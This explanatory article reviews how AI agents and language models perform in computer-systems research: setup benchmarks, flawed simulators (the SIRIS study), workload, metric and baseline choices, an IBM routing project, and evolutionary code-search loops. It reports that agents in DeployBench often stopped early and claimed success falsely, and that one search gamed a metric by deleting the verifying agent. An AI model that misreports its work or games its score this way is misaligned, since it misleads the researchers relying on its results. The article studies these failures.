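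ResearchEnvBench covers only machine learning and tested models from 2025. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a wider range of projects, with 51 tasks, 19 of them from computer systems. The agents started with a bare virtual machine and had 10 to 60 minutes. The best of the five models completed 51.0% of the tasks and the weakest 7.8%.

The best model reached 63.2% on the systems tasks alone. The average was 24% on five tasks that required building and starting a modified Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Newer models would probably do better, but these figures suggest that systems research includes some of the hardest installation work.

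Both benchmarks also leave out research code that does not work for anyone, which is a common problem. DeployBench includes only projects that its team had already got running. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) cites a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at security conferences. Only 40% came with code or other materials, and 44% of those ran successfully, which is about 18% of all the papers.

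Agents can sometimes repair old code. One DeployBench task involved SILT, a key-value store from 2011 that no longer compiled with modern libraries. GPT-5.3-Codex got it working by writing a 52-line compatibility file and changing eight other files. The repaired version might be slower or faster than the original, so a researcher using it as a baseline should compare its performance with the published results before claiming to have beaten SILT.

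The most common failure in DeployBench was stopping too early. In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent ended the work itself, and in 60 of those it reported success. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex tested one project with a small model of its own and declared the installation complete. The paper's actual experiment then failed because a library was missing. A short run of that experiment would have revealed the problem. People wrote the final check for every DeployBench task by hand.

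## Telling when the simulator misleads

Suppose a simulator predicts that a request takes 100 milliseconds under design A and 110 under design B, but it omits a 20-millisecond delay. If the delay affects both designs, the true times are 120 and 130, and A is still faster. If it affects only A, the true times are 120 and 110, and B is faster. The simulator's error for A is the same in both cases, so a researcher who knows the size of the error still has to work out whether it changes which design to choose.

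Overhead that both designs share can matter too. If it adds 2 seconds to each, A still wins, but by less than half a percent, and may not be worth building. *Effects of Detail in Wireless Network Simulation* (Heidemann, Bulusu and colleagues, 2001) gives an example from a comparison of four ways of routing data between wireless devices. Two seemed to use much less energy than the others, but the simulation had ignored the energy that radios use while merely listening, which is almost as much as they use to receive. With that included, all four came within a few percent of one another.

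Missing detail did no harm in another of their studies, on estimating a device's position outdoors. The researchers assumed that radio signals travel equally far in every direction, which is a poor assumption indoors but correctly predicted reception at 68 of 78 points in an empty car park.

### Average error and ranking

*When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the simulator picks the best design if that design's true lead over the runner-up is more than twice the largest error in any design's predicted improvement. The error is doubled because the simulator may underrate the best design and overrate its rival at the same time. If errors can reach 20 milliseconds, for example, a lead of more than 40 milliseconds guarantees the right choice. The simulator can also choose correctly when the lead is smaller, as it does when it leaves out a cost that both designs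 incur equally.

A low average error doesn't guarantee that a simulator ranks designs correctly. For example, if 100 designs have true scores evenly spaced from 0 to 1, a simulator could swap the scores of two neighbours and get the other 98 exactly right. Its average error would be only about 0.0002, but a search choosing between those two neighbours would always pick the worse one.

*APEX* (2024) describes a simulator that looks for the fastest way to divide a language model among several GPUs. Its predicted speedups were off by 10.7% on average. For one model made up of many expert sub-networks, it predicted that placing whole experts on different GPUs would be faster than splitting each calculation across them, but splitting was consistently faster on real hardware. The serving software may have had a less polished implementation of the expert method, which a simulator of the idealised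 method would miss.

Computer architects have long assumed that a simulator with inaccurate absolute numbers still gets comparisons right. Gibson, Kunz and colleagues (2000), in *FLASH vs. (Simulated) FLASH*, could check this because their Stanford group had built the machine it had been simulating for about six years. Most of their simulators predicted trends well if they modelled every effect that mattered to the program, but the researchers often learned which effects mattered only by running the hardware. One simulator without an operating system predicted that a sorting program would speed up well on 16 processors. On the real machine, 16 processors ran it only 5.3 times faster than one, partly because the real operating system arranged the data in memory less favourably. Even simulators that predicted speedups well could be off by 30% or more, which is larger than many of the improvements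 that architecture papers report.

### The SIRIS experiment

In an automated project, someone or something must make this judgement many times. *SIRIS*, a November 2026 study from KAIST and Microsoft Research Asia, tests whether language models can do it. The researchers took a simulator of AI-serving software and treated its results as correct. They then made copies, altering one computation in each, and asked models to use an altered copy as evidence when choosing the best of four designs for a given workload.

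There were seven alterations, spread over three design problems.

| Design problem | Altered computation | Pairs of workloads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which copy of the AI model handles a request | Counts at most 512 tokens of reusable earlier work | 6 |
| Which copy of the AI model handles a request | Counts reusable work only in blocks of 256 tokens | 6 |
| Where to generate the answer after processing the prompt | Gives each pair of GPUs its own network link, when transfers really share one | 6 |
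| How much of a prompt to process in each step | Skips part of the interpolation between measured costs | 5 |
| How much of a prompt to process in each step | Takes a step's cost from its largest request instead of adding up all requests | 2 |
| How much of a prompt to process in each step | Swaps the two coordinates when looking up a cost | 2 |
| How much of a prompt to process in each step | Uses a wrong interpolation formula | 2 |

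Each of the 29 pairs consists of two problems that differ only in workload. Both have the same designs, the same alteration and the same top-ranked design in the altered simulator. On one workload the original simulator also ranks that design first, so the recommendation is *upheld*, while on the other it ranks a different design first, so the recommendation is *overturned*. The alteration changes the predicted times on both workloads.

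One pair concerns which copy of an AI model should handle each request. A copy that has already processed some text can reuse that work when a new request begins with the same text. One design sends each request to the least busy copy, and another sends it to the copy with the longest matching text. When the altered simulator counts reusable text in whole blocks of 256 tokens, it treats a 928-token match as 768. This hurts the matching design more because that design relies more on reuse. The table gives the latency that 95% of requests stay within.

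| Workload | Design | Altered simulator | Original simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A request every 5 ms | Least busy copy | 1.050 s | **0.703 s** |
| A request every 5 ms | Longest match | 1.597 s | 1.233 s |
| A request every 22 ms | Least busy copy | 0.326 s | 0.230 s |
| A request every 22 ms | Longest match | 0.552 s | **0.180 s** |

When requests arrive quickly, queues matter more than reuse, and sending each request to the least busy copy is the right choice in both simulators. At the slower rate, reuse matters more, and the altered simulator overestimates latency by 206% for the matching design and by 42% for the other, which reverses their ranking.

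Thirteen GPT, Grok and Gemini models attempted every problem three times. They could read the designs, a specification of the serving system, and the altered simulator's code and predictions, but could not run anything. Nobody told them the simulator had been altered.

### Judgment and disposition

Let U be a model's accuracy on upheld problems and O its accuracy on overturned ones, both in percent. *SIRIS* defines two scores:

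judgment J = (U + O)/2

disposition D = (U − O)/2

A model that always follows the simulator gets every upheld problem right and every overturned one wrong. Its judgment is (100 + 0)/2 = 50, and its disposition is +50. A model that always rejects the simulator's choice gets every upheld problem wrong, so its judgment is at most 50. It reaches 50 only if it always finds the right replacement, and its disposition is then −50. To score above 50 on judgment, a model has to get both halves of at least some pairs right.

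With no simulator evidence, the models' judgment scores ranged from 20 to 37, close to the 25 expected from random guessing. With the original simulator, twelve of the thirteen models scored at least 97. Scores varied much more with the altered simulators. The table includes ten of the models, grouped by family.

| Model | U | O | J | D | Both halves right, of 87 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
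| GPT-6 Astra | 92 | 99 | 95 | −3 | 79 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79 | 93 | 86 | −7 | 65 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94 | 37 | 66 | +29 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87 | 39 | 63 | +24 | 30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77 | 56 | 67 | +10 | 37 |
| Grok 4.6 | 95 | 30 | 63 | +33 | 25 |
| Grok 4.5 | 100 | 2 | 51 | +49 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82 | 45 | 63 | +18 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97 | 6 | 51 | +45 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99 | 0 | 49 | +49 | 0 |

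Only GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved more than half of the pairs. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash almost always followed the simulator, so their judgment scores were about 50. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol had nearly equal judgment scores, but GPT-6 Sol followed the simulator much more often. A research group might reasonably prefer one kind of mistake to the other, depending on how serious a wrong design would be and how easily the group can test it.

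### Finding the flaw and still choosing wrongly

Across all thirteen models, 319 of the 1,238 answers that correctly named the flaw, about a quarter, still picked the wrong design. In 190 of them, the model kept a recommendation that the flaw had invalidated. In 102, it abandoned a valid recommendation, and in the other 27 it rejected an invalid one but chose another wrong design.

The two strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, made a different mix of mistakes from the others. They named the flaw in nearly every answer, and when they did, they never kept an invalid recommendation. They made 29 errors in these answers, 25 of them by abandoning a valid recommendation. Across the eight models with available measurements, abandoning a valid recommendation raised latency by a median of 14%, compared with 24% for keeping an invalid one.

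The published conversations suggest that the models often failed to estimate how much the flaw mattered. In one problem, the altered simulator predicted 2.83 seconds for a design that moves work between GPUs and 3.47 seconds for one that keeps it in place. GPT-6.1 Sol noticed that the simulator ignored competition for a shared network link. It estimated the first design's true time at about 3.03 seconds, which matched the original simulator, and still recommended that design. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the same flaw, wrote of "severe contention" without estimating the delay, and switched to the slower design. On the paired workload, Gemini estimated 2.02 seconds against a true value of 2.06 and chose correctly. These are a few selected cases, so they don't show how often a missing estimate causes the error.

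### Instructions and second looks

One remedy is to tell the model to inspect the simulator. *SIRIS* tested this on three models with one extra sentence asking them to read the code and check it against the system's specification before recommending a design. GPT-5.6 Sol read the altered code before its first answer in 7 of 174 conversations without the instruction and in 173 with it. The number of answers naming the flaw rose from 112 to 166.

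Its choices improved much less. It solved 59 overturned problems, up from 34, but only 60 upheld problems, down from 76, so its judgment rose from 63 to 68. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna also found more flaws, but its judgment fell slightly, from 59 to 57. GPT-6.1 Sol, which already read the code every time, barely changed. The instruction may have made the models suspect a problem, which would explain some of the lost trust in valid recommendations.

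The scores in the table are for each model's final choice, made after a review in which the researchers asked it to reconsider and name any limitation that mattered. This review corrected 31 of GPT-5.6 Sol's choices and introduced 10 errors, which raised its judgment score by 12 points. It corrected 17 of GPT-5.6 Terra's choices but introduced 15 errors, for a gain of only one point. Across all the models, the review corrected 179 choices and introduced 50 errors. In 46 of those errors, the model gave up a valid recommendation.

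The review gave the models no new evidence, but they could open files they had skipped. GPT-5.6 Sol had read the altered code in 4% of conversations before the review and in 80% by the end of it, so some of the benefit may have come from reading the code for the first time. The experiment did not include a fresh second attempt for comparison.

In a small side experiment, models did better when asked more specifically to consider whether the flaw affected all the designs equally and whether there was enough evidence to overturn the leading design's advantage. This is the question from the example of designs A and B. In two batches of 60 attempts each, the number of attempts that solved a pair rose from 31 to 37 and from 30 to 37. Most of the gain came from models keeping valid recommendations. Each batch used only five pairs, but the request is easy to add to a prompt.

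More simulator output did not always help either. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89 for judgment when it saw the simulator's code and settings but no results, 79 when it also saw its predictions, and 86 when it saw the detailed execution records as well.

### How far the results reach

*SIRIS* covers one kind of system and one family of simulators. Its correct answers come from the original simulator, which imitates real hardware imperfectly. *SIRIS* also reports one comparison on two real GPUs. Both versions of the simulator recommended the policy that had the fastest response there, so the comparison doesn't show a model improving real performance by rejecting a simulator's recommendation.

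The multiple-choice format also makes the task easier than research in some ways. The right design is always among four options, and the researchers dropped problems whose evidence did not support a clear answer. Every flaw contradicts a written specification, so a careful reader can find it by comparing two documents. The flaw in the PostgreSQL buffer-cache simulator was harder to find because its initial instructions did not specify that the progress of running scans mattered.

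The *SIRIS* task is harder than research in one way, because agents could not repair a suspected flaw and run the simulator again, as they normally could in research. They had to estimate the flaw's effect from the code, so the scores may underestimate what the same models could do with ordinary tools. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026) describes MechSim, a system that maps a simulator's mechanisms explicitly and lets a language model reason about how they behave when the simulator runs.

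### Newer models

Judgment tended to improve with newer models in all three families, and especially quickly in OpenAI's Sol line. GPT-5.6 Sol, previewed in June (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, 2026), solved 30 pairs. GPT-6.1 Sol, launched on 29 September (Schenck, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, 2026), solved 65. Nearly all of that gain came between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol.

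Newer models may do better partly because they investigate more without being asked. GPT-6 Sol read the altered code before its first answer in 34% of conversations, while GPT-6.1 Sol always did. Reading the code does not explain the whole gap, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 40 pairs when told to inspect it. The ability is also becoming cheaper, which matters in a project that has to judge hundreds of results. GPT-6.1 Sol costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra at standard prices, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*.

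If the trend continues, models will soon solve nearly all problems of this kind, and *SIRIS* will need harder ones. The results already make it reasonable to let the best models review a simulator's recommendations, with a test on the real system when they disagree with one. There is less reason to rely on older or smaller models, which mostly repeat the simulator's choice.

A more capable model can do worse if it sees only a flawed score, because it is better at finding designs that score well. *Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) studied this with genetic circuits, where a computer could score all 21,362 designs in both a simple simulator and more detailed ones. Claude Opus 4.5 found the simple simulator's top-scoring design in 86.4% of runs, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 60.0%. But Opus's designs did slightly worse in the detailed simulators, by about 5% of the range between the best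 and worst designs. The difference was barely statistically significant, and some of the detailed simulators measured a different property, such as the burden on the cell's growth.

### Choosing which designs to retest

Flynn also tested a two-step cascade, which used about a third of the budget to retest the simpler simulator's top designs in a more detailed one. The average excess loss fell from 0.305 to 0.016, on a scale where 1 is the full range between the best and worst designs. Using the entire budget on the detailed simulator gave a loss of 0.034, because Flynn could examine fewer designs. Flynn chose the one-third share using the same data, so another project might need a different split.

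Retests can also focus on designs with similar predicted performance. If a third design, C, has a predicted time of 300 milliseconds, a real test of A or B is much more likely to change the decision than a test of C. Wang and colleagues developed a method that chooses tests this way, using past errors to estimate which result would be most useful. In a driving simulation with eight candidates, it reduced the average loss from choosing the wrong one to 0.0055, compared with 0.0435 when the same number of tests were spread evenly. The benefit was also substantial in one simplified poker game, but small in another and unclear in a set of multi-agent games. Some of the remaining candidates were so close that the available tests were too noisy to tell them apart.

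## Choosing workloads, metrics and baselines

Even with a faithful simulator, a claim can be false because of the workloads the researcher runs, what they measure or which baseline they compare with. In *Polymorph* (2026), language models wrote caching policies that run inside the operating-system kernel. On the short runs that guided the search, these policies kept up with existing ones. On longer runs that the search had not used, the best of them raised throughput by 2.9% over LRU, a simple policy that drops whatever has gone unused the longest. Two other existing policies, LFU and LHD, beat LRU by 3.9% and 4.2%, so a comparison with LRU alone would have wrongly suggested that the new policy improved on existing ones.

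### Workloads

The best caching algorithm varies with the workload, since some workloads mostly request new objects and others keep returning to the same ones. *Vulcan* (2025) shows this by running 17 algorithms on 106 recorded traces, each from a different customer. The choice of traces can therefore determine which algorithm performs best. *Vulcan* treats this variation as a reason to design a specialised policy for each setting. Later traffic from the same customer is a good test of such a policy, but a claim about caches in general also needs to be tested on traffic from other customers.

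A search that uses only a few workloads may overfit by finding a policy suited to their accidental features. To guard against this, researchers usually hold out some workloads from the search and use them only for the final test.

In the spot-scheduling study described in *Barbarians at the Gate*, the team held out only part of its test data. It used 30% of the traces in each configuration to score candidates during the search, then reported results on the full set, including those traces.

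This can't explain the whole result, though. The best policy saved 7% more than Uniform Progress on average and at most 16.7% more on any one trace. Even if it had saved 16.7% more on every trace used in the search, those traces would have contributed only 5 percentage points to the average (0.3 × 16.7). If all traces count equally, the policy must have saved an average of at least 2.8% more on the unseen ones. The papers do not give a separate figure for those traces.

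Both versions of the Berkeley group's paper also report that limiting the search to a single pattern of spot availability worsened performance on unseen workloads. Neither gives the size of the loss, and the appendix they cite describes a somewhat different comparison. In that comparison, the team set aside 70% of the data for testing and ran the search once on all of the remaining 30% and once on only 3% of that portion, which is less than 1% of all the data.

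In the December version, Cheng and colleagues note that the greedy policy, Uniform Progress and the AI-written policy ranked in the same order both times. The smaller sample could still have reduced the savings without changing the order. Their advice to use varied traces is sensible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. They also recommend a separate validation set and a penalty for long programs, which discourages hard-coding answers.

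In their database work, Cheng and colleagues had a language model help choose the workload. The task was query rewriting, which changes a query into an equivalent one that the database can often answer faster. For example, a nested query can be replaced with a join, which combines tables directly. Apache Calcite, a popular rewriting tool, offers many rewrite rules, and the best combination differs from query to query. The team first tried to evolve one rewriting policy against whole benchmarks, but there were too many combinations to test and progress soon stalled.

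They then had the model plan the experiments. After each round, it examined the measured times and chose which queries and rules to test next. If a sequence of rules had sped up one query, the model tried it on queries with a similar structure. It also looked at queries that no rules had sped up, and when a query slowed down, it tried to find which rule was responsible. The system skipped rules that could not apply and combinations that had slowed similar queries. PostgreSQL ran every experiment, so the times were real. After five rounds, the accumulated results had produced a policy in ordinary code that picks rules based on a query's features.

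Tests chosen this way are deliberately unrepresentative, which does no harm if the final test is independent. Here, the final test was only partly independent. Each type of query had two variants with different constants; the search used one, and the final evaluation used both. Results on the second variant show that the policy works when the constants change, but the study did not test it on queries with new structures. Each of the two benchmarks also had its own policy.

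### Metrics

The same group's study of database indexes had a problem with its metric. An index lets a database find rows without reading a whole table. Indexes take up storage, so a program called an index advisor selects the most useful ones within a storage budget. Running every query to test a selection is slow, and most earlier research relied instead on the database's estimates of how much work the queries would need.

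Those estimates can be badly wrong. On TPC-H, the advisor DB2Advis reduced the estimated cost by 49.7% and another advisor, Extend, reduced it by 42.6%, but queries ran about 8% slower with DB2Advis's indexes. The estimates assume that the database reads every page from disk, even when the page is already in memory, and they are often wrong about how many rows a join will return. When Cheng and colleagues used estimated cost to score candidates, the search favored candidates whose estimated improvements did not appear in practice.

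They therefore had a language model look for a better score. It proposed several, including mixtures of estimated cost and measured time, and the outer loop checked the resulting policies on the real database. Measured time alone was good enough, but it was so noisy that the difference between two identical runs was often larger than the difference between algorithms. Taking the median of several runs did not solve this.

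Execution records showed that this happened because queries were pushing one another's data out of memory and background tasks were interfering. The outer loop arrived at a stricter procedure that runs each query once to warm the cache and then measures it in isolation, with the queries always in the same order.

With this score, the search found a policy whose indexes made queries 6.3% faster than Extend's did on TPC-DS, the standard set of analytical queries used in the search. A similar gain of 5.8% on TPC-H, which the search had not used, is good evidence that the policy did not simply overfit to TPC-DS. The new policy looked about 9 percentage points worse on TPC-DS by estimated cost, so a search that relied on the estimates would probably have rejected it.

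The researchers' choices affect these percentages too. They excluded eight long-running queries that indexes barely help, so the gain over the complete benchmarks would probably be smaller. Warming up the cache makes measurements more repeatable, but conditions in a busy database vary more.

### Combining several metrics

Many search tools need a single score for each candidate. The table-reordering formula combined two goals with fixed weights, but other formulas make the trade-off depend on how well the candidate is already doing. For congestion control, Cheng and colleagues used this one, with throughput in gigabits per second:

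score = e^(throughput − 20) − queue length/100

A drop in throughput from 20 to 19 gigabits per second lowers the score by 0.63 points, as much as adding 63 to the queue length. A drop from 15 to 14 lowers it by only 0.004 points, as much as adding less than half a unit to the queue length. A candidate that sent no data would score about 0, which is higher than the −0.1 for a candidate with full throughput and a queue length of 110.

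The search did not exploit this, and its best program cut the average queue length by 49% with almost the same throughput. Still, a few extreme cases like these would be easy to work out before starting a search.

A combined score also does not show which part improved. *Barbarians at the Gate* scored expert-balancing programs by giving equal weight to how evenly they spread the load and how quickly they ran. The best program spread the load no better than the baseline, but it ran in 3.7 milliseconds instead of 19.6. The value of that saving depends on how often a system needs to rebalance.

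Some requirements, like the spot scheduler's deadlines, work better as strict limits than as terms in a weighted average. In a study on compressing an AI model, the score combined the results of two accuracy tests with the compressed size, and candidates that exceeded fixed limits scored zero.

Even a single, simple metric can reward the wrong thing. In another Berkeley study, teams of AI agents wrote software and lost points for each coordination failure that an automatic checker found, including failures in verifying the work. One search eliminated verification failures by removing the agent that did the verification. The resulting team completed only 30% of programming tasks, compared with 53% for an earlier version that had added more verification.

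### Baselines

The query-rewriting policy's speedup on DSB, a benchmark based on TPC-DS with more complex queries, varies widely depending on the baseline and the metric.

| Baseline | What is measured | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PostgreSQL alone | Average time to rewrite and run a query | 6.8× |
| PostgreSQL alone | Median time to run a query | 1.5× |
| R-Bot | Average time to run a query | 4.0× |
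| R-Bot | Average time to rewrite and run a query | 33.9× |

The choice of metric also determines which baseline is hardest to beat. R-Bot, the strongest published rewriter in the comparison, consults a language model about every query, which takes over a minute on average. It is a stronger baseline than PostgreSQL alone if only running time counts, but much weaker if rewriting time counts too, because the rewriting usually takes more time than it saves.

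The average and the median differ because a few queries improved enormously. One took more than 300 seconds in PostgreSQL alone and 0.25 seconds with the new policy. That matters a lot to anyone who runs such queries, but the median better reflects the effect on a typical query.

Even a suitable baseline can be unfair if the researcher has tuned it for a different goal. This happened in an IBM project, along with several other mistakes.

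### The IBM routing project

IBM researcher Vishakha Ramani describes the project in Computer Architecture Today's *Lessons from using an AI coding agent in LLM systems research*. The project concerned how to route requests to language models. Serving a request has two phases. A GPU processes the whole prompt, and then the same GPU or another one generates the answer one token at a time. When one GPU does both, a long prompt delays every answer that GPU is already generating. The system can instead send the prompt to a GPU reserved for processing prompts and then transfer the intermediate results to the GPU that generates the answer. This avoids delaying the other answers, but the new request may have to wait for the reserved GPU and the transfer.

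Ramani's team wanted a router that considered both the new request and those already in service. The main metric was goodput, the share of requests that met targets for time to the first token, average time between tokens, and total time. The team tested the router in BLIS, a simulator it had built. BLIS skips directly from one event to the next (*Simulate Before You Scale*, 2026), and the team could replay the same requests under different routing choices. An AI coding agent implemented the routing rules, generated workloads, ran the experiments and checked the outcome of each request.

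The team first needed to know how many requests per second the simulated GPUs could handle. The agent tried a range of arrival rates and accepted each one at which the GPUs completed requests at least 95% as fast as they arrived. The GPUs failed this test at 3.0 requests per second but passed at 3.5.

Ramani reviewed the experiment and asked what the measured capacity represented physically. The agent traced the calculation and found that it divided all completed requests by the time until the last one finished. That time included the start of the run and a final period when no new requests were arriving. Suppose 300 requests arrive over 100 seconds and the last finishes 10 seconds later. The calculation gives 300/110, or 2.7 requests per second, which is 91% of the arrival rate. The GPUs would fail the test even if they had kept up with arrivals throughout.

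The team replaced this test with runs that kept the GPUs busy, and counted only the requests completed during the middle 80% of each run. With identical GPUs, capacity was 14.4 requests per second for interactive traffic but 0.256 for reasoning tasks, which have much longer answers. In the final experiments, the team set the load as a percentage of each workload's capacity.

One component predicted how long a request would wait before a GPU admitted it. A diagnostic version was allowed to know how long the answer would be, while the version for real use had to estimate this. Both received a record containing the true length, and the version for real use relied on it, so its predictions used information from the future. The actual wait was typically 1.29 times the prediction. This result was mediocre enough not to seem suspicious, and it passed the team's first checks.

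The researchers then asked why the two versions gave identical predictions when the true and estimated lengths differed. The agent traced the value through the code and found the leak. The team separated the data for the two versions and withdrew the 1.29 result. The agent also checked every function that could pass future information to the predictor.

*AgentServeSim* (2026) describes a simulator designed to keep candidate policies from using information that a real system would not have. The policies run unchanged in real serving software. Two policies found with the simulator reduced average completion time by 0.5% and 2.8%.

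An early estimate of the delay from using the reserved GPU added up four delays, including the time to process and transfer the prompt and the wait in the queue at the GPU that would generate the answer. But these delays overlap, because the queue gets shorter during the transfer. In Ramani's example, processing and transfer take 8 milliseconds and a 6-millisecond queue clears in the meantime, so only 8 milliseconds pass, but the estimate was 14. This made the reserved GPU look like a worse choice than it was, and more samples would not have helped because the error was in the formula.

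The researchers asked which events had to finish before others could begin. The agent replayed the recorded times and showed where the events overlapped. A first fix removed the double counting, and the team then replaced the formula with a step-by-step simulation of the queue.

The simplest baseline for the new router sends a fixed share of prompts to the reserved GPU. The agent initially used the share that had produced the highest completion rate in the capacity tests. Ramani asked why that share should also let the most requests meet their targets.

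The split of prompts between GPUs that gave the highest completion rate usually didn't give the best goodput. For interactive traffic on identical GPUs, completion rate was highest when 40% of prompts went to the reserved GPU, but goodput was best at 80% to 100%, depending on the load. Once the researchers had defined a separate selection for each metric, the agent could run both. The final comparison covered 18 conditions, combining three workloads, two sets of GPUs and three levels of load.

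| Method | Mean goodput |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed shares, tuned for completion rate | 0.9198 |
| Fixed shares, tuned for goodput | 0.9296 |
| New router | 0.9327 |

Against the fairer baseline, the new router's lead fell from 0.0129 to 0.0031, which is about three more successful requests per thousand. The router did better in 11 conditions, tied in three and did worse in four. The team tuned the fixed shares on separate request sequences and tested every method on four held-out ones. Ramani gives no margin of error for the difference. The claim is now that the router stays close to the best result under varied conditions without anyone having to find the right share in advance.

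### Who caught the errors

In all four cases, a question from the researchers led to the correction, and the agent then did much of the work of finding the cause or running the new tests. Ramani had expected the researchers to supply the idea and the agent to handle implementation and experiments. This division of labor failed because small implementation details changed what the experiments meant. The agent usually accepted the task as described. For example, when the researchers called the delay a sum, it implemented and tested a sum.

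Unlike the flaws in *SIRIS*, the mistake at IBM was sometimes in the instructions, so checking the code against them would not have revealed it.

This is one project, described by its own researcher, with no comparison to the same work done by hand. People make all of these mistakes without AI, and the account can only include those that somebody caught. Ramani does not name the agent's model, so it is unclear whether a current model would have raised more of the questions itself.

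The team now asks four questions about every major result:

1. What does the metric represent in the physical system? Asking this exposed the faulty capacity test, and a similar question about the order of events exposed the overlapping delays.
2. What does the system know when it has to act? The wait predictor should not have known the length of an answer in advance.
3. Are the load and the settings fair to every method? The fixed shares had been at a disadvantage because the agent had tuned them for a different goal.
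4. What can the evidence establish, and what would make the team withdraw the claim?

Agents can help answer these questions. Ramani recommends asking agents to build a test that could prove each claim wrong, which now takes much less effort.

### Recording the choices

Outside readers have a harder time judging these choices because they usually see only the final workloads, metrics and baselines. Another post on Computer Architecture Today points out that human researchers also tune systems and discard candidates, but that an agent can revise all these choices much faster. The agent often revises them in response to the same evaluator whose results later support the claim.

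The number of attempts matters because some will look good by chance. Suppose a new method is no better than the baseline, but each combination of workload and metric has a 5% chance of making it look better. After 20 independent combinations, the chance of at least one false success is 64%. If a paper describes only the successful combination, readers can't tell how many were tried.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested how much access to logs and code helps a language model detect four faults in the output of automated research systems: poorly chosen benchmarks, data leakage, misused metrics and selective reporting of the best results. Given only the generated paper, the model was right 45.5% to 57.5% of the time, depending on the fault, which is about as good as guessing. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy to between 70% and 80%, but it still missed a third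 of the cases of selective reporting and wrongly flagged 27% of the cases without it.

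## Searching for a solution

Once a researcher has a problem statement, an evaluator, suitable workloads and a fair baseline, a program can do much of the searching. Most published searches use the ADRS loop, in which fixed rules determine the language model's input and the model writes one candidate solution at a time. In some newer systems the model also runs its own experiments or plans the whole search.

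### One turn of the loop

Expert balancing is a convenient example. An AI model's experts (its sub-networks) are spread across several GPUs, and each piece of text passes through only a few experts. A GPU with too many heavily used experts delays the other GPUs. Whenever demand shifts, a balancing program has to compute a new arrangement of experts.

*Barbarians at the Gate* divides the loop that improves such a program into five components. One turn goes like this:

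1. The prompt generator combines the researcher's problem statement with the current balancing code, a few earlier candidates and their scores.
2. The solution generator sends the prompt to a language model, which returns an edited version of the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new program on recorded loads and returns a score. It can also return error messages or written comments from another model.
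4. Storage keeps the program with its score and feedback.
5. The solution selector picks which stored programs go into the next prompt.

The loop repeats until a candidate is good enough, the budget runs out or the researcher stops it. Researchers can read the candidates as they appear and add advice to later prompts. The model's only information about the search comes from the prompt, so the selector strongly influences what the model writes next.

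### Keeping a variety of candidates

The simplest selector always picks the highest-scoring program. This makes quick progress at first, but the candidates soon become small variations on one idea, and ideas that need several rounds of work to score well never get those rounds. A selector that picks at random wastes rounds on weak programs. AlphaEvolve combines two older techniques to get some of the benefit of both selectors, as does OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on it.

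A search can keep several separate populations, called islands. Each island develops its own candidates, and the search occasionally copies the best ones to other islands. If one island gets stuck on a poor design, the others can continue searching.

The other technique, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into kinds and keeps the best of each kind. Suppose the best program so far is long and scores 0.8, and a new, much shorter one scores 0.6. A selector that ranked only by score might discard the new program. MAP-Elites keeps it if it beats the other short programs, so a later prompt can still build on it.

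In simplified form, the two techniques fit together like this:

```
repeat until the budget runs out:
    island = the next island in turn
    parent = a program from island (usually strong, sometimes random)
    child  = language_model(problem, parent, other programs, scores)
    score  = evaluator(child)
    kind   = (length of child, how different it is from the others)
    if island has no program of this kind, or child beats it:
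        keep child as the best of its kind
    every few rounds:
        copy the best programs to other islands
```

For their December experiments, Cheng and colleagues set OpenEvolve to keep 100 programs on five islands. It divided each of the two features into ten bands, allowing up to 100 kinds of program. Each prompt included three top-scoring programs and two chosen for variety.

### OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve

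The same experiments compared OpenEvolve with two other open-source frameworks, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve. All three run the same basic loop but differ in how they choose programs and what they show the model.

| | OpenEvolve | GEPA | ShinkaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program to build on | A strong or random program from one island | A program that does best on some test case | A strong program, with a preference for unusual ones and those with few descendants |
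| What else the model sees | Other strong and varied programs | Detailed results from a few test cases | Six other programs and written advice |
| Filter on new candidates | None before the full test | Must first improve on a small sample | Only correct programs can have descendants |
| Model calls | One per round | About one per round | One per round, plus 12 every ten rounds to write the advice |

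GEPA's rule can favour a program with a lower average score. Suppose program A scores 9 and 2 on two traces, B scores 2 and 9, and C scores 6 on both. C has the highest average, but GEPA builds on A and B because each has the highest score on one trace. A later candidate might combine their strengths.

Cheng and colleagues ran each framework three times on ten problems, first with GPT-5 and then with Gemini 3. They report that OpenEvolve gave the best result in nine of the 20 combinations of problem and model, ShinkaEvolve in eight and GEPA in six. These counts add up to 23, which is too many for 20 combinations with only one reported tie. Counting the best average score for each combination in their published results gives ten for OpenEvolve, seven for GEPA and four for ShinkaEvolve.

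No framework did best on every problem, and some of the winning margins were tiny. On table reordering with GPT-5, the three frameworks averaged 0.710, 0.713 and 0.712. The gaps were larger on the spot scheduler, where only GEPA had a lower average cost than Uniform Progress, the published method. Cheng and colleagues attribute GEPA's success on problems like this to its use of separate results for each trace.

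GEPA did badly where the evaluator was noisy. In the congestion-control study, small random differences in start times changed the scores, and GEPA's small-sample test rejected 89% to 97% of its candidates. With GPT-5, it made no improvement on its starting point. OpenEvolve did better, probably because one unlucky score matters less in a large population.

### The expert-balancing case

The balancing program spreads groups of experts across machines, makes extra copies of the busiest experts, and assigns the copies to GPUs. The researchers measured balance as the average GPU load divided by the highest GPU load, so a perfectly balanced arrangement scores 1.

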